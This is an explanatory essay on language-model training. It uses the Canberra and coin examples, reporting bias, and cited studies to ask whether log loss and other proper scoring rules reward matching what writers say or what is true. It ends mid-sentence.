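# Does next-token log loss reward tracking the world or tracking what writers say?

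## Next-token prediction, log loss and calibration

A large language model is a statistical model of written text. It takes a passage as input and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing. At each point in the text, the model predicts what comes next, and a formula scores the prediction against what the writer wrote. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, often many billions of them) to improve the score. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are first trained this way.

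Most people who use these models want to know things about the world, such as whether two drugs interact or when a law came into force. Training compares the model's predictions only with text, so it is an open question how far it gives the model accurate probabilities about the world that the text describes. Answering that question requires some terms from machine learning and forecasting.

### Tokens and contexts

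A language model predicts tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this vocabulary may contain whole words, parts of words such as "ing", punctuation marks and even the space between words. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer strings are split into several. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of DEEPSEEK, which a model receives as D, EEP, SEE and K. They suggest that this is one reason why a capable model, asked how many Ds the word contains, answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials, because its input does not show the letters within each token separately.

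The context is the text that precedes the token to be predicted. The model uses the context to compute a probability distribution over the next token, which gives each token in the vocabulary a non-negative number, with all the numbers adding up to 1. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens, too many for a person to give each one a probability, as Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues point out in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022).

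Suppose a model is given the context "She filled the kettle and made a pot of" and assigns a probability of 0.80 to "tea", 0.15 to "coffee", 0.01 to "soup" and 0.04 to all other tokens combined. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "Earl" has probability 0.005 after "a pot of", and "Grey" has probability 0.98 after "a pot of Earl", then "Earl Grey" has probability 0.005 × 0.98 = 0.0049. A model that predicts one token at a time therefore defines a probability for any sentence or book.

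### Log loss

Developers score the model's predictions in this training with log loss, also known as cross-entropy. For a single prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the writer of the kettle sentence continued with "tea", the model's loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22 nats. For "coffee" it would be −ln 0.15, or 1.90 nats, and for "soup" it would be 4.61 nats. Lower is better. The loss is zero only if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without bound as that probability approaches zero.

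Over a text of $T$ tokens, log loss is the average

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and everything to the right of the bar is its context. Because the logarithm turns products into sums, a model with a lower total loss is exactly a model that gives the whole training text a higher probability. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) accordingly defines the training objective as maximum likelihood and treats minimising cross-entropy as its practical form.

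A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8 nats, at every position. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of about 7.4, which *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) describes as an even choice among about seven tokens. Changes in the loss depend on ratios, so halving the probability of the actual token always adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.40 or from 0.02 to 0.01. The formula has no term for truth and uses only the probability the model gave to the actual token. Probability given to other tokens affects the loss only by leaving less for that one.

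Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects to score best by reporting the probability she actually assigns to the event being scored. In next-token prediction, that event is the appearance of a particular token.

People are also bad at predicting tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues paid 60 people to guess each next token in random passages of web text. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by present standards, beat every participant. Part of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens, since it shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were complete words. Still, models of that generation were better than people at predicting tokens and worse at answering questions, so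 a low loss on text does not by itself show that a model answers questions well.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model is trained only to predict text. The assistants that people talk to have also gone through further training, called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares one model of each kind on the input "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, part of a news item about an executive order and the fact that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences that Bush was president and gives the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the right name, but the base model's output resembles fragments of web pages because web pages make up much of its training text.

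Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with the same log loss on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and developers train a second model on those comparisons to score answers as people would. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, normally with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Lambert describes a newer addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which applies the same kind of optimisation where a program can check the result.

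The change in how the model is scored matters more here than the change in style. Under supervised fine-tuning, the model still estimates a distribution over text, though the text comes from a narrower and more careful set of writers. Reinforcement learning scores each complete answer by its reward, so the argument that a proper scoring rule favours true probabilities no longer applies directly. Current systems combine both stages. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", with crowd workers contributing preference choices. The effect of log loss on a model's probabilities is therefore easiest to study in the base model, before later training has altered them.

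### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a certain probability happen with that frequency. In an example from the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), it snows on 90% of the days for which the forecast was a 90% chance of snow. Forecasts and frequencies have to agree at each level of probability separately, a requirement that Kalai and colleagues credit to the statistician A. Philip Dawid, writing in 1982. Agreement on average is much too weak. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster could announce a 10% chance of rain before every wet day and a 90% chance before every dry one. Her average forecast would be 50%, which matches the frequency of rain, but anyone who took her forecasts at face value would be better off without them.

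The usual way to check is a reliability diagram. Take a model that has answered 200 factual questions and attached a confidence to each answer. The first step is to sort the answers into bins by confidence; the second is to count how many in each bin are correct. With invented results:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0 points |
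| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 15 points |

The diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point for each row of the table. If the model were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. The 50% point does, but the other two lie below it. At those points the model was overconfident, meaning it was right less often than its confidence implied, and the gap grew as confidence rose. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence. Published diagrams generally use more bins. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), for example, uses ten.

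Expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. For this table, it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105.

A model can have a low calibration error and still know very little. The model in the table got 131 of its 200 answers right. If it had given every answer a confidence of 65.5%, its calibration error would have been zero, but those confidences would not have helped a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes such a model as having no calibration loss and no refinement, where refinement is the degree to which forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. Log loss penalises both poor calibration and a lack of refinement.

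A language model's "probability" can mean either the probability it assigns to the tokens of an answer or a stated probability, such as "70%", that it writes in its reply. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, argue that researchers often treat such quantities as interchangeable when there is no reason to expect them to agree. Reports that base models are well calibrated, and that they lose this calibration after reinforcement learning, may therefore hold for one kind of probability and not the other.

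Calibration is always relative to some class of events, and for a base model the natural class is tokens. The model is calibrated as a predictor of text if tokens it gives a 30% probability come next about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Such a model could still give poor probabilities for matters of fact if the writers it predicts are wrong about them often enough.

### "The capital of Australia is"

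Someone who gives a language model the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is" may be asking which city is the capital or which city the writer of the sentence is about to name. The capital is Canberra, but some writers name Sydney. The mistake is common enough that VisitCanberra's *11 things Americans might not know about Australia's capital* lists "It's not Sydney" first.

Which city is Australia's capital and which words will follow "The capital of Australia is" are different questions, and they depend on different evidence. "Canberra" becomes a more likely continuation if the sentence appears in an encyclopedia, and "Sydney" becomes more likely if it appears in a list of popular misconceptions or a ten-year-old's homework, but the source doesn't change which city is the capital. A perfectly informed writer may also name no city and continue with "a planned city" or "smaller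 than most visitors expect", so the two questions would differ even if writers were never mistaken.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, drew this distinction with the sentence "The first person to walk on the Moon was". In his view, someone who gives it to a model is really asking which words are most likely to follow it in the vast body of public text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to that question. He argued that knowing which word tends to follow a phrase is not the same as knowing the fact, and called confusing the two a "profound category mistake". But he also allowed that a model can encode a great deal of knowledge about the everyday world, in the sense that an encyclopedia does. The Armstrong example shows why, since enough writers name the right astronaut to make the true continuation the most probable one. On Shanahan's account, RLHF only changes the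 question to something like which likely words users and raters would approve of.

Predicting what a writer will say differs from knowing what is true, but people can disagree about how much the difference matters in practice. A model that predicts writers well may need to represent much of what they know and also their errors, because the training text, as Kalai and colleagues put it, "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". Next-token training scores only how well the model predicts the text. Where the text names "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Sydney", even though the capital is Canberra. The question is how far this score still rewards a model for getting the capital right.

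## What belief a proper scoring rule rewards

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and its outcome into a number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted weather forecasters into "playing the system", so that they forecast something other than what they expected. He proposed taking the difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counting the kind of weather that occurred as 1 and every other kind as 0, then squaring the differences, adding them up and averaging over all forecasts. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Brier scored ten real rain forecasts at 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who announced a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. Brier warned that forecasters could not expect to beat this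 rule by putting down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

The logarithmic score goes back to a lecture that the statistician I. J. Good gave in September 1951, reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*. A general theory followed over the next decades, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, put it in its modern form. Suppose outcome $i$ has probability $q_i$, and a forecaster who reports the probabilities $p$ earns $S(p,i)$ if $i$ occurs. Her expected score is

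$$S(p,q)=\sum_i q_i\,S(p,i).$$

The rule is proper if $S(q,q)\ge S(p,q)$ for every $p$ and $q$, which means that no report has a better expected score than the true probabilities. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p=q$. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, but log loss is a penalty, so the best report has the lowest expected log loss.

### The optimum under log loss

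For a language model, the outcome is the next token. Let $q_i$ be the share of writers who continue a given context with token $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to that token. The expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i q_i\ln p_i \;=\; -\sum_i q_i\ln q_i \;+\; \sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

The first part is the entropy of the text distribution. It measures how much writers differ in what they put next, and it doesn't depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text distribution to the model's report, which is the extra loss from reporting $p$ when the writers' shares are $q$.

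The KL divergence is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that $\ln x\le x-1$, with equality at $x=1$ alone. Summing over the tokens that some writer uses,

$$-\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}\;\le\;\sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}-1\right)=\sum_i p_i-1\;\le\;0.$$

Both inequalities become equalities only if $p_i=q_i$ for every token. The expected loss therefore has a single minimum, at the text distribution.

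### Certainty about Canberra

Suppose that 80% of the writers who begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", 15% with "Sydney" and 5% with "Melbourne". The shares are invented, and each city counts as one token. A model that reports exactly these shares has an expected loss of

$$-0.80\ln 0.80-0.15\ln 0.15-0.05\ln 0.05=0.613\text{ nats}.$$

A model that gives Canberra 99% and the other two cities 0.5% each is closer to the truth about Australia. Its expected loss is

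$$-0.80\ln 0.99-0.20\ln 0.005=1.068\text{ nats}.$$

When the writer names Canberra, the model that is nearly certain of the true capital does slightly better than the model that matches how often writers name each city. But its loss is 5.3 nats when the writer names another city, which happens one time in five. Its average loss is therefore 0.455 nats higher, which is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

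If log loss scored reports on which city is actually the capital, instead of on a writer's next word, the outcome would be Canberra every time. The 99% report would then lose 0.010 nats and the 80% report 0.223, so log loss would favour the near-certainty that it penalises in next-word prediction.

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) give a similar example based on a survey of American adults, roughly 10% of whom said that the Earth is flat. They argue that a model with access to the scientific evidence should not assign a 10% probability to a flat Earth merely because 10% of people believe in it. But a model would have to assign that probability to minimise its log loss on the survey answers.

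### Whole documents

Training covers long texts, and one might hope that a model does better on a whole document by getting the facts right, even if it does worse on some of the tokens. The chain rule of probability, which makes a document's total loss the sum of its tokens' losses, excludes this. The KL divergence for a document $x$ breaks up in the same way:

$$D\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim q}\Big[D\big(q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

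Here $D$ is the KL divergence, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the contexts that writers produce. No term is negative, so the total is zero only if the model matches the writers at every position in every such context. Such a model also gives each complete essay or web page the probability with which people write it. If 70% of the writers who name Sydney as Australia's capital go on to mention the Opera House, the best forecast at that point is 70%, even though the passage already contains an error.

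### Other scoring rules

Switching from log loss to another strictly proper rule would not favour the truth, because the best expected score would still come only from reporting $q$. Under Brier's rule, the expected penalty for reporting $p$ exceeds the minimum by $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$, which is zero only at $p=q$. The spherical score divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the forecast vector, $S(p,i)=p_i/\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}$. Its expected value is largest when $p$ and $q$ point in the same direction, and since the entries of each add up to 1, they must then be equal.

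All strictly proper rules share this optimum for a geometric reason. Gneiting and Raftery prove the general result, which they trace to John McCarthy (1956) and Leonard Savage (1971). With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the true probability $q$ of one of them, is a strictly convex, bowl-shaped curve. The expected score of a forecaster who always reports the same $p$ is a straight line, because it averages two fixed rewards with weights $q$ and $1-q$. The line touches the curve at $q=p$ and lies below it everywhere else, so the fixed report does as well as an honest one only when $p$ is the true probability. Any strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule in this way.

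The table applies five rules to the Australian example. The linear score is the reported probability of the city the writer named. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the writer named the city with the highest reported probability.

| Report (Canberra / Sydney / Melbourne) | Log loss (lower is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Spherical score (higher is better) | Linear score (higher is better) | Accuracy (higher is better) |
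|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 0.613 | 0.335 | 0.815 | 0.665 | 80% |
| 99% / 0.5% / 0.5% | 1.068 | 0.394 | 0.801 | 0.793 | 80% |
| 100% / 0% / 0% | infinite | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 80% |

All three strictly proper rules give the best expected score to a prediction that matches the share of writers who use each continuation, though they penalize certainty by different amounts. Replacing one rule with another therefore cannot make a model predict what is true instead of what writers say.

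The linear score isn't proper. It favours certainty about Canberra only because Canberra is the most common answer. If 80% of writers named Sydney, a model certain of Sydney would score highest. The teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* includes the two-outcome version as an exercise, in which a forecaster who minimises absolute error should announce 100% for anything she thinks more likely than not.

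Accuracy has the same bias towards the majority and discards even more information. It is proper but not strictly proper, since every report that puts Canberra first gets the same 80%. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a model can reach 100% next-token accuracy while misrepresenting the distribution it learned from. If a model must give one answer, accuracy also favours always giving the most common one. A model that drew its answer at random in proportion to the writers' shares would match the next writer 66.5% of the time, against 80% for a model that always answered "Canberra".

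### Why language models use log loss

Log loss depends only on the probability assigned to the token that came next, a property statisticians call locality. Brier's rule is not local, because its penalty also depends on how the forecast divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. With more than two outcomes, log loss is the only rule that is both local and strictly proper, apart from versions that rescale it or add terms the forecast cannot affect. Gneiting and Raftery cite José Bernardo's 1979 proof of this, and *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites it too.

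Suppose the reward is a smooth function $s(x)$ of the probability $x$ given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster maximizes the expected score by reporting the probabilities $q_i$ they believe, then moving a small amount of probability from one outcome to another must leave that score unchanged to first order, so $q_i\,s'(q_i)$ must be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, this holds for all possible beliefs only if $x\,s'(x)$ is constant, which makes $s$ a logarithm plus a constant. With two outcomes, the condition relates only $q$ and $1-q$, and Brier's rule also satisfies it.

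Locality matters because there are so many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. Computing a Brier score for one whole text would require the squared probabilities of all the others, while computing log loss requires only the probabilities of the ten tokens that appeared.

Shao and colleagues avoided the difficulty by applying the Brier and spherical scores to each token, where the model already computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. They trained translation and summarisation models from scratch under each rule. On all three datasets, models improved fastest and performed best with log loss, followed by the spherical score and then Brier. Shao and colleagues suggest that log loss benefits from larger gradients early in training and from settings that earlier researchers had tuned for it.

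When they instead began with a model trained on log loss and switched rules for the last part of training, translation improved a little. On English to German, BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.6 to 28.0 with Brier and 28.1 with the spherical score. The gain was larger when they fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, with BLEU on the same language pair reaching 29.2 with Brier and 25.4 with log loss. But in the smaller translation model, where they tracked the scores during fine-tuning, log loss became markedly worse as the other two scores improved. That could not happen to a model already at the optimum that all three rules share. Real models stop short of that optimum, so the choice of rule affects which errors remain. BLEU measures the quality of a chosen translation, so these results are not evidence that any of the rules makes a model more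 truthful.

When researchers use a second scoring rule only to evaluate models, it tends to agree with log loss. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) estimates a Brier score from pairs of samples, since two independent samples match with probability $\sum_j p_j^2$. Across ordinary language models at different stages of training, this score had an almost linear relationship with log loss, with a correlation of −0.966.

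Log loss and the Brier score differ most over rare events, where log loss penalizes a model much more heavily for giving a possible continuation far too little probability. Suppose a token follows a context once in a thousand times and a model gives it a probability of one in 100,000. The error adds 0.0036 nats to the expected log loss but only 0.000002 to the expected Brier penalty.

### What "incentive" means in training

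People often say that log loss gives a model an incentive to report its true beliefs. The phrase comes from what Gneiting and Raftery call elicitation, in which a forecaster already has an opinion and decides what to announce. If she cares only about her expected score, a strictly proper rule gives her no reason to announce anything but that opinion. People often care about other things, though. A risk-averse forecaster may move her report towards 50% to make her payment more predictable, and GreaterWrong's *Scoring Rules* notes that forecasters may be overly cautious under the log score because it penalizes overconfidence so heavily.

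Gneiting and Raftery distinguish elicitation from estimation, in which a statistician uses the same scoring rule to fit a model's parameters to data. Pretraining is estimation, so no one has to choose a report, and the argument does not require the model to want a low loss or to hold an opinion before it produces its output.

A language model computes a raw number, or logit, for each token, then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. Under log loss, each training example pushes up the logit of the token that appeared in proportion to one minus its probability, and pushes down the logit of every other token in proportion to its own probability. For the model that gives "Canberra" 99%, the push on that logit is +0.01 when the writer names Canberra, which happens four times in five, and −0.99 when the writer names another city. The average push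 is 0.80 × 0.01 − 0.20 × 0.99 = −0.19, so training lowers the probability of "Canberra". At 80%, the average push is zero. For any token $i$, the average push is $q_i-p_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of writers who use the token and $p_i$ is the model's probability for it.

Saying that log loss gives a model an incentive to report the text distribution therefore means that these pushes balance when the model's predictions match that distribution. The model's predictions do not move the balance point, because the writers finished their texts before training began.

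### Finite models and rare facts

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) says that a strictly proper rule guarantees recovery of the true token distribution. The guarantee applies to a model that can represent any distribution and whose score is averaged over everything writers might have written. Real models can't represent every distribution, and they are scored on only a sample of what writers might have written.

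A training set contains only a sample of what writers might have written, and almost every long context in it occurs just once. A model achieves the lowest possible loss on that sample by memorising it and giving each recorded token a probability of 1. If a context appears once in the data and is followed by "Sydney", such a model would give "Sydney" a probability of 1 there. A model can produce something like an 80–15–5 split only by treating many similar contexts as alike, and strict propriety does not determine which contexts are similar.

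The model also has a limited number of parameters, which all contexts share. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, show that this limit most affects contexts with many plausible continuations. In their simplified model of a network's output layer, a context with $k$ equally likely next tokens takes up about $k$ times as much capacity as a context with only one. They then trained a small network on text generated from known word frequencies to compare its predictions with the true distribution. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the KL divergence was larger where the continuations were more varied, and the network gave some probability to words that never followed. They found the same pattern when they compared two larger models, OLMo-2 1B and 13B, using the 13B model's predictions in place of the unknown true distribution. The Australian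 example is as uncertain as an even choice among 1.8 tokens, so the effect would be slight there.

Even a fact that all writers agree on may have little influence on training if they seldom mention it, because each context counts towards the average loss in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose one token in a billion depends on the name of an obscure village's founder, and learning the name would reduce the loss at that token by 5 nats. The average loss would fall by 5 billionths of a nat. Reducing the loss by 0.001 nats on the choice between "a" and "the", at one position in a hundred, would lower the average 2,000 times as much. Strict propriety ensures that learning the founder's name lowers the expected loss, but a model with limited capacity can lower it more by using its parameters for other predictions.

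*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reports that Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models of several sizes on 400,000 fictitious profiles they had generated. The largest model, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40% accuracy on entities that appeared four times in the training data. Below a certain frequency, the models wrote grammatical profiles with the wrong details. The sentence patterns recurred across the whole collection, so they contributed much more to the average loss than the details of any one profile, which contributed almost nothing.

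## When the probability of a sentence equals the probability of an event

Log loss is lowest when the probability a model gives a continuation equals the share of writers who continue the context that way. Sometimes that share is also the probability of an event. Suppose a website publishes the result of every toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The word after "The coin landed on" is then "heads" 60% of the time, so a model that gives that word the right probability also gives the right probability for the coin. Most text matches the events it describes less closely.

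### From outcomes to words

One can treat a writer as a channel, in the sense in which engineers speak of a noisy telephone line. An outcome goes in and words come out, with probabilities that depend on the outcome. The probability of reading "heads" is then a sum over outcomes $o$:

$$P(\text{“heads”})=\sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{“heads”}\mid o).$$

Here "heads" has to cover every wording that means heads. Wagner and Abend point out that a model divides its probability between "heads" and longer versions such as "the coin landed on heads", and that it is unclear where to count "probably heads".

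Suppose writers find heads more worth mentioning than tails, so they report 90% of a fair coin's heads and 60% of its tails, and they never lie. On average, 100 tosses produce 45 reports of heads and 30 of tails, so 60% of the reports name heads. A model predicting the side named in a report minimizes its expected log loss by giving heads a probability of 60%. If it gave heads the coin's true probability of 50%, its expected loss would be 0.020 nats higher per report.

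Someone who knew both reporting rates could undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. The 45 reports of heads stand for 45/0.9 = 50 tosses, and the 30 reports of tails for 30/0.6 = 50. In general, if the coin lands heads with probability $\pi$, writers report heads at rate $r_H$ and tails at rate $r_T$, and a share $t$ of the reports name heads, then

$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r_H}{r_T}.$$

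Selective reporting multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two reporting rates, here 1.5. A model can't infer that ratio from the reports alone. If 60% of the reports name heads, the coin could land heads 60% of the time, with heads and tails reported at the same rate. It could also be the fair coin above, or a coin that lands heads one time in three, with heads three times as likely as tails to be reported. The best prediction is the same in all three cases, so even a model that had worked out the rates from other evidence would have to predict 60% at this point in the text.

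Allowing for false reports shows what it takes for the two probabilities to agree. Let $a_H$ and $a_T$ be the chances that a writer writes "heads" after the coin lands heads and tails, and $b_H$ and $b_T$ the chances that she writes "tails". The share of reports that name heads is

$$t=\frac{\pi a_H+(1-\pi)a_T}{\pi(a_H+b_H)+(1-\pi)(a_T+b_T)}.$$

For $t$ to equal $\pi$ for every coin, writers must never name the wrong side, because a coin that always lands heads requires $b_H=0$ and one that always lands tails requires $a_T=0$. For the coins in between, $t=\pi$ then requires $a_H=b_T$, so writers must be as likely to report a toss that lands heads as one that lands tails. They could report only one toss in a thousand, as long as they chose which tosses to report without regard to the result. They must also have seen the result, because otherwise they couldn't write "heads" only when it is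 true.

Writers' errors may cancel out for a particular coin. If writers report every toss but name the wrong side 10% of the time, heads will still make up 50% of the reports for a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the share will be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%.

### Reporting bias

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, gave the name reporting bias to the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In a collection of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. They also compared mentions of crashes with American accident statistics for 2006. Dividing one by the other gives a rough reporting rate for each kind of crash:

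| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries and includes fiction, so the last column is only a guide to relative rates. Even so, the average plane crash gets roughly 18,000 times as many mentions as the average car crash. Planes account for 23% of the mentions in the table and 0.002% of the crashes. To predict the next mention well, a model trained on this text would have to give planes a probability far higher than their share of crashes.

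Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. People leave out what everyone knows, so they write "a blue pencil" but seldom "a yellow pencil". They also write about what interests them, however common or rare it is. How often they mention an event also varies by genre. A sports page reports more matches and fewer burglaries than the rest of the newspaper, so a single correction for the whole training set would be wrong almost everywhere.

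Some of what people leave out can still be inferred from the text. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person normally has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Gordon and Van Durme suggest learning ordinary facts from sentences like these, which either presuppose the usual case or report an exception to it.

### Green bananas

Wagner and Abend cite the colour of bananas as a case in which text probabilities are misleading. The example comes from *The World of an Octopus* by Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), who found "green banana" 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. If nine bananas in ten were yellow and the rest green, writers would have to be about 39 times as likely to mention a green banana's colour as a yellow one's to produce that ratio.

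To see whether models inherit such distortions, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. They then had 14 text-only models complete sentences such as "Most bananas are". The models' colour rankings agreed more closely with phrase counts from books (average correlation about 0.63) than with the human ratings (about 0.40 to 0.43). The phrase counts also fit Grice's principle. Writers put a colour word before 5.6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and before 20.3% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts.

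But the book counts are of words that come before "banana", while the models were completing a statement about most bananas. Someone who writes "most bananas are" is probably about to name the typical colour. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with larger models. RoBERTa, a fairly small model trained to fill in hidden words, still ranked "green" first after "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color". With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model chose the right colour for 82% of the objects with one typical colour, and Google's PaLM 540B for 81%. The smallest GPT-3 model was right for 20%, while picking the most frequent colour in book phrases was right for 44%.

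As the models grew, their agreement with human ratings kept rising while their agreement with phrase counts levelled off. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how writers use words such as "most", though they did not count what writers put after those words. If that is right, RoBERTa's "green" was a poor prediction of the text as well as a false statement about bananas, and reducing log loss would correct both errors. The reporting rates that matter are those for the exact context, and in some contexts writers report almost faithfully.

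More training helps little when writers rarely state a fact in any context. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined the captions used to train models that take both images and text. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, state where one object lies relative to another, while the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Counts, negations and statements about before and after are rare too. Larger models, more captions and captions translated from other languages did not produce the corresponding skills. Asking annotators to include such information did help, because it changed what they reported.

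### Coins that land heads

Wagner and Abend's other example is that models give heads a higher probability than tails. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave open models 50 variants of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They recorded the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" and rescaled each pair to add up to 1. Every model gave heads the higher probability. They then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands heads, and varied the figure. Base models generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, regardless of the stated figure. Models trained to follow instructions matched the figure somewhat better, mainly when the prompt described a coin that always or never landed heads.

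Writers may well favour heads, especially when they make up a toss. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) cites experiments by Maya Bar-Hillel and colleagues in which over 80% of the sequences people invented began with heads. If half the tosses in a collection of text were real, with heads and tails reported equally often, and writers invented the other half with 80% heads, then 65% of all the tosses in the text would be heads.

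Gupta and colleagues did not measure how often writers name heads in the training text, so their results can't separate a bias in the text from a mistake by the model. The models' failure to adjust to the stated figure looks like a mistake, because someone who has just written that her coin lands heads 10% of the time will surely go on to report tails more often than other writers do. Examples worked better than descriptions, and including just three past tosses in the prompt brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true rate, though even a hundred did not make them match it fully.

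### Guessing an unseen outcome

Wagner and Abend also consider a writer who hasn't seen the toss and has to guess how the coin landed. Suppose she knows that it lands heads 60% of the time. If she cares about accuracy, she should always give the most likely answer, as when guessing which city the next writer will name. She will be right 60% of the time if she always says "heads", but only 52% of the time if she says "heads" at random in 60% of her guesses.

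If all writers guess in this way, the probability of "heads" in the text is 1. Log loss then rewards a model for predicting "heads" with certainty, even though no writer believes the coin is certain to land heads. A model that gave "heads" 60% would incur a loss of 0.51 nats on every guess. The frequency of "heads" in the text would match the coin's only if writers knew the coin's true probabilities and guessed each side at random with those probabilities, which would make their guesses less accurate.

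Guessing destroys information that selective reporting preserves. Anyone who knows the reporting rates can infer the coin's bias from the text, but if writers always guess the likelier side, a 51% coin and a 99% coin both produce a text that always says "heads". When writers have different evidence, some will guess tails, and the share who say "heads" will depend on the coin again. But that share measures how many writers think heads is likelier, rather than the probability of heads. Wagner and Abend mention the extreme case of many independent judges, each of whom is right 60% of the time. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time, so the 60% share who give an answer can greatly understate the probability that it is correct.

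Wagner and Abend accordingly distinguish three distributions, which they call completion, response and event. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, with the reporting rates of 90% and 60% used earlier, they give three different probabilities of heads:

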